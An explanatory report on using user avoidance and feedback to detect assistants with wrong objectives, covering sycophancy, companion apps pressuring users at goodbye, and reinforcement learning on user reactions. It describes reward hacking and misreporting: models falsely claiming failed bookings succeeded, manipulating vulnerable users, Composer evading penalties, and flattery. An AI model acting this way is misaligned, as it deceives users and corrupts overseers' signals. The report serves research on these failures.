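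Users may struggle to tell whether they miss a model's warmth or its agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three versions the same instructions about tone, but people still felt most understood by the one that agreed with them. When a protester writes that only GPT-4o "understood", the word could refer to its kindness, its skill at following what they meant, or its habit of taking their side. OpenAI could have tested this by offering protesters an equally warm but less agreeable version, without telling them which version they were using.

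OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model would say things like "good question" more often, and that OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people.

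The low figure does not show that almost everyone had come to prefer the newer models, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and people had to select it themselves. Wu also notes that since September 2025, ChatGPT had been able to switch to another model when a conversation became emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Users who wanted GPT-4o for those conversations therefore had less reason to select it.

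We cannot tell from the posts how many people felt this way either. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. People may also exaggerate their feelings when they post for an audience.

Only 2.3% of the protesters' posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's assistant. Lai suggests that many people saw their companion as tied to OpenAI's model, so switching to a competitor would not bring it back. Such attachment can keep people using a product they complain about, so a company that looked only at departures would underestimate how unhappy its users were.

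### Advice that users may regret

People can also come to depend on an assistant in ways they later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using software that summarises conversations without showing them to the researchers. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

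One example of disempowerment involves someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values, so a driver who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is not disempowered.

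A transcript rarely shows what someone believed before the conversation or did after it, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the conversations they examined, or fewer than 1,500 in total. Cases were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones.

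In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users across 50 to 100 or more exchanges, down to the emojis, and told them how long to wait before sending them. Users took the text almost unchanged and came straight back to ask what to say next. In a usage log, these people would look loyal and highly engaged. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later told it they regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". In other conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them.

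Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This held for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. A developer looking for these problems would therefore have been less likely to find them in disliked conversations than in liked ones.

People may have rated these conversations highly because they like having someone confirm their suspicions or make a hard decision for them. They may also have been grateful for real help at a difficult time, since a conversation can carry a risk without doing any harm. If people rate relationship advice higher than help with code, the topic could explain part of the difference. Sharma and colleagues point out that some people may want to defer to the assistant, which their definition does not treat as harmful in itself.

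Users may also rate a response before they see its results. Someone who presses thumbs-up on a well-written message to an ex-partner has not yet seen the reply. If a week later they regret sending it, they are unlikely to go back and change the rating. A developer could learn more by asking for a second rating after the user has seen what happened.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 around then, but the researchers warn against blaming these or any other models. Different kinds of people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more and brought it more personal problems. The data come only from people who chose to rate a conversation, so the trend may not hold for Claude's users in general.

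It is also unclear how many of these cases reflect a wrong objective. An assistant that confirms a delusion may have failed to recognise it, in which case a more capable model with the same objective would do better. But if an assistant asked for romantic scripts aims to satisfy each request, a more capable model would write better messages and give users even less reason to write their own. Whether that is a fault depends on whether users would, on reflection, endorse relying on the assistant this way, and neither their ratings nor their continued use can show that.

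### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

In the cases so far, people stayed because they liked what they were getting. Some companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, also pressure people who try to leave.

In 2025 researchers examined how six such apps responded to a goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each. The goodbyes came from a language model posing as a user, although the researchers' summary describes them as real. The model exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then sent a standard goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The apps' replies were genuine, so the audit shows how the apps behave after a short conversation, but not how often real users meet this behaviour. In data from three apps, nearly a quarter of real users said goodbye, and the rest did not.

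The researchers classified 37% of the replies as emotionally manipulative. In some, the companion told the user they were leaving too soon. In others, it said it would suffer without them or described physically holding them back. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app that never used these tactics, and including it lowers the figure to 31%.

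To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and people could then stop or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies, with the plain farewell worded more coolly, and rated how likely they would be to quit an app that sent it. The last column of the table comes from that experiment.

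| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it has not had an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

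All five replies kept people in the conversation longer. The hint of one more thing to say had the largest effect, drawing almost 16 times as many messages as the plain farewell, though the researchers describe this as up to 14 times more. The hint worked equally well whether people had chatted for 5 minutes or 15.

Statistical tests linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. Curiosity drove the response to the hint, with people writing back to ask what the companion wanted to say. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, as they told the companion off and left. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and about three-quarters of those people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many said so politely, and some reassured the companion.

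A company that counted messages would therefore record a person's attempts to leave as engagement. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an impulsive self keeps a person going after the reflective self wants to stop. Here, people had already said they wanted to stop, and the app's reply drew them back in.

People who read messages using the more forceful tactics were much more likely to say they would quit, and a company that compared quitting rates over several months might notice this. Hinting that there was one more thing to say was by far the best tactic for keeping people in the conversation, but it did not significantly change their intention to quit. It therefore distorts the record of when people want to leave more than any other tactic, and is also one of the least likely to drive them away.

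The experiments may not reflect ordinary use well. The researchers told participants to say goodbye and wait for the reply. Participants had only just met the companion, and those in the second experiment had no app to quit. A user with a long attachment to a companion might react more strongly when it seems hurt, or might forgive it more easily.

The audit does not show why the apps behave this way. A developer may have written the tactics into the companion's instructions, or the model may have learned them from human conversations or from training that rewarded longer sessions. If the aim is to keep people talking, a more capable companion would be better at finding what makes each user stay. It would probably rely more on curiosity and less on pretending to grab people's arms, which would give users less to object to.

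### Faults that users cannot see

Users may not recognise flattery even when they can read the whole answer. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people described the sycophantic model as fair or objective about as often as the critical one. Labelling an answer as AI-written made people trust it less, but the answer changed their view of the dispute just as much.

Other faults leave nothing for the user to notice. Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to add up spending from twelve monthly files, and one of the files is missing. If the assistant says so, she may be annoyed, send a correction or look for the file herself, and the problem will be visible in the log. If it adds up the other eleven and says nothing, she gets a total and thanks it. Her reaction would make the assistant that hid the problem look better than the one that reported it.

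The strength of avoidance as evidence therefore depends on how many users notice the fault. Suppose 60% of people who notice a serious fault stop relying on the assistant, while 10% of everyone else stops for unrelated reasons. If every affected user notices, stopping is six times as likely with a faulty assistant as with a sound one, a likelihood ratio of 6. If only one in ten notices, 15% of the faulty assistant's users stop, and the ratio falls to 1.5. The ratio for staying rises from 0.44 to 0.94, so continued use is almost no evidence that the assistant is sound.

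As with the false reports from coding agents, a reviewer could not tell from the log alone whether the omission came from poor ability or a wrong objective.

Some users eventually discover the error. If the office manager learns of the missing month when an auditor queries the total, she may stop using the assistant that day. In the log, she would look like a satisfied user who left weeks after the faulty answer, and an engineer who examined only her last few conversations would find nothing wrong.

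## What happens when systems are trained on users' reactions

A developer who trained an assistant on the office manager's complaints and thanks would teach it to hide missing files.

Systems are usually trained on users' reactions through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes a reply, a program uses those reactions to give the reply a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Scoring well in a way the designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*.

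### Four ways to get fewer bad reactions

Suppose a company trains its writing assistant so that people delete fewer of its suggestions. Four different changes would achieve this.

| Route | What the writing assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Remove the fault | Suggest sentences that the writer wants |
| Avoid the occasion | Make suggestions only where she is almost certain to accept them, or where the log does not record deletions |
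| Hide the fault | Make a false reference look so plausible that she leaves it in |
| Change the user | Persuade her of the view that it promotes |

The rate of recorded bad reactions, B, is roughly a product of four numbers:

B = o · f · n · c

The developer records a bad reaction to a share B = o × f × n × c of requests. Here o is the share of requests where the developer would record a bad reaction if there were one, f is the share of those where the reply has a fault, n is the share of those faults that users notice, and c is the share of noticed faults that users object to. If o is 0.8, f is 0.2, and n and c are both 0.5, B is 4%. Halving any one of the four reduces B to 2%. Training that uses only B rewards all four changes equally, so it will tend to produce whichever is easiest.

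Avoiding the occasion can be good for users, as when the filter that called a coding model less often spared programmers some interruptions. The formula also leaves out objections to faultless replies, such as unwelcome truths. A system can prevent these objections by telling people something more pleasant. That counts here as hiding a fault, because the pleasant reply is worse in a way the user does not see.

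### Cursor's five-hour training loop

Cursor's code editor has a coding agent called Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company trains the agent on programmers' reactions to it. They argue that a simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite well but can't copy the programmer as accurately.

Each round of training begins with programmers using the current version of Composer. Software in the editor turns what they do into signals, and Cursor converts billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these sessions into rewards. Cursor then adjusts the model and runs tests to check that the new version is not significantly worse at anything important. If the results are good, Cursor releases it. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The speed matters because users may have been reacting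 to behavior in an old version that the current one no longer shows.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in live tests on its users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, 100 dissatisfied messages would become about 97. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge whether such small differences are reliable. The shorter delay alone may have pleased some users. As with the vibe-coded projects in SWE-chat, programmers may also keep more code because they check it less.

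Two failures show how the reward could rise for the wrong reasons. In the first, Composer learned to send malformed tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and some of its calls are malformed and do nothing. Cursor originally discarded those examples from training. Training therefore made failed attempts at difficult tasks less likely but did not discourage malformed calls, which gradually replaced the failed attempts.

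To see why, suppose that a success earns +1, a failure earns −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If Composer has a 20% chance of success, trying earns 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, on average. A malformed call is discarded, so it scores better than trying on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. In the terms of the table, Composer avoided the occasion. The programmer's task still failed, but the failure didn't reach the training data. Cursor fixed the problem by treating malformed calls as negative examples. If they also earn −1, trying is never worse than making a malformed call.

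The second failure involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it had not written. It began to put off risky edits by asking the programmer questions. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never penalized further questions, and Composer edited code less and less often.

Composer can also avoid having edits rejected by asking a question instead of editing, and this can make the usual measures look better. Suppose programmers make 100 requests, of which 80 lead to easy edits and 20 to risky ones. If they keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones, they keep 80 of the 100. If Composer asks a question in place of every risky edit, they keep 72 of 80. The share of edits kept rises from 80% to 90%, although the programmers get eight fewer useful edits. The number of dissatisfied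 messages may also fall, since most people probably answer a needless question rather than complain about it.

Cursor discovered the problem when monitoring showed a steep fall in how often Composer edited code. Cursor then changed the reward to stabilise the rate, though Jackson and colleagues do not say what the change was.

Unwanted habits also appear when no live users are involved. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, where the model started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. Cursor monitors for such behaviour and occasionally adds rewards to correct it.

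### Simulated users and the failed booking

In both of its failures, Composer exploited how Cursor recorded users' reactions. In an earlier experiment, models learned to manipulate the users themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the test conversations.

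In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if the user had given a thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if the user had given a thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups and repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings.

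| Setting | What the simulated user rated highly | What the model learned | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling | To encourage the wish | Hide the fault |
| Help with a booking | A booking that seemed to be going well | To claim success, or discourage the user from booking | Hide the fault, or change the user |
| Advice about a risky choice | A conversation after the risky choice had turned out well | To leave out the dangers, so that more users made the choice | Change the user |
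| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | Hide the fault |

In one booking conversation, a simulated user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton* for a parents' anniversary and gives the date and theatre. The assistant calls a ticket tool, which returns a database error. The user doesn't see the call or the error. If the assistant admits that something went wrong, the user tends to give it a low rating.

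Training produced three other responses to such errors. Often the model falsely reported that the booking had succeeded, which hid the fault. Sometimes it questioned whether the user should book at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If this talks the user out of the trip, they no longer want a ticket and have no reason to complain about not getting one. The model could also carry on as if it had never called the tool and ask for more information, which hid the error for the moment and postponed any complaint.

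The simulated conversations ended before any user could arrive at the theatre and find they had no ticket, so the lie never lowered the model's rating. The tool also failed every time. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how common it is.

At first, all the simulated users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore tried mixtures in which only some users did, and gave the model notes on each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable group.

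The notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent, which made them easy to identify. But the model learned even faster in a version with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, where the only clue to a user's type was whether they liked red or blue. In another version, both types of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

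Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was.

The second remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in the therapy and political settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. GPT-4o-mini missed much of this steering even though it had access to the failed tool calls and was instructed to treat hiding an error as deception, perhaps because a question about the weather looks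 like ordinary advice.

The same pattern appeared in three sizes of Gemma-2, Google's open model, up to 27 billion parameters. All these models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's assistants. A stronger model might detect the harm more reliably, or it might find subtler ways to raise its rating, and the experiment cannot show which. The researchers expect better training methods to make the manipulation more effective, but their attempts to train on conversations of up to ten turns were too unstable to test this.

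### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI gave real users a model with a related fault. In reinforcement learning, the company combines several rewards, including ones for correct answers, safety and whether users like the reply. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, and according to OpenAI it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Flattery hides a fault behind a pleasant reply, but fuelling someone's anger may also change the user.

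The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, including the ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. It believes their combined effect weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can push a model towards flattery. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up less than a third of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall. Above a third, the flattering reply does, and training favours it. These scores are invented, but they show how an update could have this effect while ratings remained a minor part of the reward.

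Before the launch, OpenAI's usual tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave generally good results, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signs from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

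The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same ratings as the new reward. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up by flattering users would probably do well in such a trial. The expert testers' doubts were more useful because they did not depend on those ratings.

The update went out on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and other signals for the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also made sycophancy tests part of its release process and committed to holding back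 a model over behavioural problems even when trials with users look good.

Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an instant rating, but it still would not reveal a fault that people never discover.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured what happens as users' reactions gain more weight in training. They used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They call hearts implicit feedback, although this report defines them as explicit. Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart. They chose hearts because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week.

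Researchers trained a small model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change in hearts. The researchers then used the predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train three versions of a larger model, which they tested on live users. The versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

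| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The increases are small in absolute terms. A million replies receive about 1,000 hearts at the baseline rate, and would receive about 1,097 and 1,280 with the other two versions.

The model learned to say goodbye from its training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart because people often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. With the highest weight on hearts, the model began to end conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. Even the version with a weight of 0.1 could answer a greeting by saying that it had been nice to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many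 follow-up questions as the baseline. This is a form of the second route, but the model created occasions for good reactions as well as avoiding occasions for bad ones.

The goodbyes cannot explain most of the extra hearts. If messages with a goodbye were still twice as likely to get a heart, their rise from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by only about 2%. Han and colleagues found that the replies had also become more cheerful, and that hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Someone who wants cheerful company may have been better served, so part of the increase could come from fixing a fault. But helpfulness fell, at least according to a scoring model trained on paid annotators' preferences. The heart predictor was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

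The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. This would prevent hearts from making up for a low helpfulness score, as they can under a weighted sum.

Another project at Meta did not use such predictions as a direct reward. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained programs to predict users' reactions, such as replying within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up, and found four problems.

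People tended to give a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to the clarifying question that had made it possible, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also gave a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, when flattery and good wishes are common. The share of positive reactions varied between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, and a predictor could score well just by recognising the activity. The predictor also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

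The first problem is the reverse of what happened at Cursor. Cursor's model asked too many questions because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Meta's predictor penalised questions because users rarely rated them. In both cases, the number of questions did not depend on whether the user's request was clear.

Nie and colleagues therefore took their main reward from trained annotators and used predicted reactions only to help choose training examples. Even so, use per active user fell by 2.9% when Meta gave version 12 to real users. A scoring model based on user conversations had rated that version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the model into kinds of reply that the scoring model could not score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

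Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% per active user. Increasing use was the goal, so these figures do not show that people were better off. Companion apps that pressure people when they say goodbye also get more messages. Other results look more like faults being fixed, such as the fall in the share of replies that broke a character's instructions, from 26.6% to 5.8% up to version 8, as rated by a language model.

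### Learning from recorded complaints

Developers can also train a model on old conversations. The model then never interacts with the people whose reactions it learns from, so it cannot learn by trial and error how to stop them from complaining. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this approach because complaints are more common than praise. In its collection of ChatGPT conversations, a language model had labelled about 12% as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied.

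For each request x, the method pairs the reply that drew the complaint, y⁻, with a new reply from the model in training, y⁺. The model writes the new reply after seeing the complaint and an instruction to do better. The training then minimises this loss:

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a reply, π₀ is the probability a frozen copy assigns to it, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the model makes the new reply more likely, and the disliked reply less likely, than the frozen copy does. Wang and colleagues repeat the training with fresh replies from the improved model. Nobody checks that each new reply is better than the disliked one, so the method depends on the new replies being better often enough.

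On a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 48.7 to 51.7 and a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 55.1 to 58.4. A rival method that used the praised replies as good examples reduced the smaller model's score to 37.9 after two rounds. Complaints may therefore be more useful than praise for training, though the rival method also differed in other ways.

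Some of the improvement may come from longer answers. On a second benchmark, the smaller model's win rate rose by 9 percentage points, but by only 3 points after a correction for length. Still, these results are more encouraging than the mixed ones Liu and colleagues got from chat complaints. Wang and colleagues also found no increase in toxic replies or in the success of attempts to break the model's safety rules.

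*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), co-written by Meta's Jason Weston, also reports clear improvements from training on users' written feedback and conversation history. It used fixed data as well, but its authors expect much larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own users. Such a model could also learn to influence its users' reactions. Training on fixed data prevents this, but it does not reveal faults that the original users did not notice. Benchmarks cannot show whether users of the trained models would have complained less, or why.

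### Whether real users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any step between a user's action and the reward. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with in live training. In a simulated test, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users "trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempt at cheating becomes a bug report.

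Meta's version 12 supports them, because the scoring model rated it highly but real people used it less. Simulated users can also be unrealistically agreeable. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users are more sycophantic than the assistant, the reverse of what happens in real conversations. This makes it uncertain how often the behaviour in the booking experiment would arise with real people.

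This objection is weaker against the result with 2% of users, which requires only that a few people reward harmful replies. A more serious doubt about that result is whether a developer would have enough ratings from those people. Williams and colleagues had a rating for every conversation, but Meta gets a heart on one reply in 1,000. If vulnerable users give hearts as often as others, a million replies would yield about 20 hearts from them. That may be too few to learn from, but Meta trained its predictor on 100,000 hearts, about 2,000 of which would come from vulnerable users at the same rate.

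Cursor's own failures do not support its argument very well. The malformed calls and needless questions did not fool programmers, but the reward did not reflect their frustration. Cursor found the needless questions because it tracked how often Composer edited code. A reward hack can serve as a bug report only if someone is tracking a measure that the hack makes worse.

Real users also rewarded the wrong behaviour at OpenAI and Meta. People in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering GPT-4o, and Meta's users gave the most hearts to the version with the lowest helpfulness score. Users helped expose the GPT-4o problem, but only after the full public launch.

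Cursor's claim is most convincing where people find out quickly whether the work is good. Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, which is long enough to run the code and see it fail. The simulated evidence is a better guide where users give a rating before they see the consequences, as with a booking, a message to an ex-partner or medical advice. Both situations can arise in the same product, since a programmer will soon notice a button that does nothing but may keep code with a security hole for years.

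Asking users for a later rating would help with the booking, but only if enough of them gave one. Suppose an honest report of the error gets 3 out of 10, and a false claim of success gets 8 at the time and 1 after the user discovers the truth. If the developer replaces the first rating with the later one whenever a user provides it, lying scores better on average until about 71% of users provide a later rating. The developer could avoid depending on later ratings by checking the booking system directly and penalising every claim of success without a matching booking.

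## Study designs that tell the explanations apart

A developer can't look up whether an assistant has the wrong objective the way they can look up whether a booking exists. An investigator who knows only that people avoid an assistant must first rule out other explanations, such as a price rise or an awkward interface. Several study designs can help, and companies and researchers have already used most of them, though often for other purposes.

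### Changing the suspected objective for some users

Suppose a company suspects that its assistant pads its answers because training rewarded long conversations, and that the padding drives users away. The most direct test is to train a second version without that reward, check that it is as capable as the first, and randomly assign users to one version or the other, with the same interface and price. If fewer people give up on the new version, the old reward was probably driving some users away. News stories and employers' rules cannot explain the difference, because they affect both groups alike.

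Adding a third group that uses a more capable model trained on the old reward helps distinguish a wrong objective from poor ability. The figures in this table are invented.

| Version | Users who stop within a month |
|---|---|
| Current assistant | 30% |
| More capable model, same reward | 29% |
| Equally capable model, reward changed | 20% |

These results would suggest that the problem is the assistant's objective. If the figure had fallen to 20% with the more capable model and stayed at 30% with the changed reward, the results would suggest that the problem is the assistant's ability.

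It is hard to change an assistant's objective without changing anything else. Shorter answers, for example, also appear sooner, and users might like that regardless of the assistant's objective. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, largely avoided this problem with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity while it writes. Adding theirs made Meta's Llama-3.1-70B more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or confiding in them. Subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They created five versions, with strengths from −1 to +1, and a study with 297 people confirmed that the vector changed this tendency without making the replies noticeably less coherent.

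They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness did not differ, which is further evidence that the versions were about equally capable. However, people with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and became more eager to seek AI companionship in future, although their emotional and social health had not detectably improved.

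A one-day test would have greatly overstated how much people liked the relationship-seeking versions, and a test that measured only avoidance would have missed the attachment. The experiment is therefore easier to interpret if avoidance falls when a company removes a suspected objective, since the objective was probably putting people off. If avoidance rises, the objective may still be wrong, because people can like something that does them no good.

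Engagement and attachment both peaked when the strength of the change was +0.5 and were lower at +1. If a company turned an overbearing companion down from +1 to +0.5, its users would be happier with it but also more attached to it. A company that compared only those two strengths might wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

Many commercial tests change too much at once to isolate the effect of one objective. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test of a newly trained assistant against the existing one, with about 6,700 users in each group. Users disagreed with the new assistant about 16% less often, and the share who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. Sessions became 19% shorter, which the company might have mistaken for disengagement if it hadn't also counted returning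 users. Because users were assigned at random, the new training very likely caused these changes. But users also agreed with the assistant more and expressed more appreciation, so these measures can't show whether it served them better or only pleased them.

The paper also warns against treating each session as independent evidence. Its users averaged more than eight sessions each, and someone who dislikes an assistant in one session will probably still dislike it in the next. Counting sessions instead of users would have made the margins of error almost three times too small.

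### How Google measured ad blindness

People may need months to learn that an assistant's suggestions are not worth reading, so a short experiment can end before the avoidance begins. Google had this problem with its search ads. Showing more ads can raise revenue at first, but if the ads are poor, people learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this form of quiet non-compliance *ads blindness*.

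Running the experiment for longer does not solve the problem by itself. People who see extra ads click differently partly because they have different ads in front of them and partly because of what they learned from earlier ones. The immediate effect is often much larger than the learned one, and it shifts with the seasons and with other changes to the search engine. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, separated the two effects in three steps:

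1. Show both groups the same ads, to check that they behave alike.
2. Show one group more ads for about three months.
3. Show both groups the same ads again. Any difference that remains comes from what people learned in step 2.

For example, suppose both groups click on 10% of ads at the start. During the three months, the group with extra ads clicks on 7% of them. When both groups see the same ads again, the comparison group still clicks on 10%, while the group that had extra ads clicks on 9%. About one percentage point of the three-point drop was learned, and the rest was an immediate effect of having more ads on the page.

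This procedure produces no result until the three months are over, so Google added a second comparison. Each day it showed the extra ads to a new random set of users who normally saw the usual number. These users saw the same ads as the long-term group but had not been seeing the extra ads for weeks. The difference between the two groups therefore measured how much the long-term group had learned so far. Across ten changes to the number or ranking of ads, the learned effect levelled off along similar curves.

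Google identified users by cookies, small files that people can delete, so an oddity of long-lived cookies might have produced the same pattern. Hohnhold and colleagues think this unlikely because ad quality predicted how much people learned to ignore or notice ads, and an oddity of cookies should not depend on ad quality. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) measured quality by how relevant the ads were and how good the pages behind them were. Google then cut the number of mobile search ads by about half over two years and reported benefits for users and the business.

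The company with the padded answers could do the same by giving one group the padding for three months, then giving everyone the same version and checking whether that group still skipped more of each answer. If so, the group had learned to skim from the padding. The company would also have to count the people who left during the three months, since the padding may have affected them most. The method is also slow. Each change takes months to study, and Hohnhold and colleagues remark that it is odd to have so little data at Google.

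Companies can study even longer-term effects by leaving a small random group out of their changes. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis studies a group of users to whom Facebook had shown no ads for nine years. Facebook had set the group aside to measure the combined effect of many experiments. An AI company could keep a few users on an assistant that it never trains on their reactions, and check every year whether they use it differently from everyone else.

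### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Experiments test one suspicion at a time, but a log contains dozens of behaviours to interpret. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) proposes starting from one behaviour with a clear meaning, called an *anchor*, and using it to work out what the others mean.

Suppose a writing assistant has a "not useful" button. The developer assumes that people press it only for suggestions they do not want, and that half of all suggestions are unwanted. People press the button for 2% of all suggestions, which means for 4% of the unwanted ones. Among suggestions that people accept and then rewrite, they press it for 3%. If people are equally willing to press the button for any unwanted suggestion, 3/4 or 75% of the rewritten suggestions were unwanted. In general,

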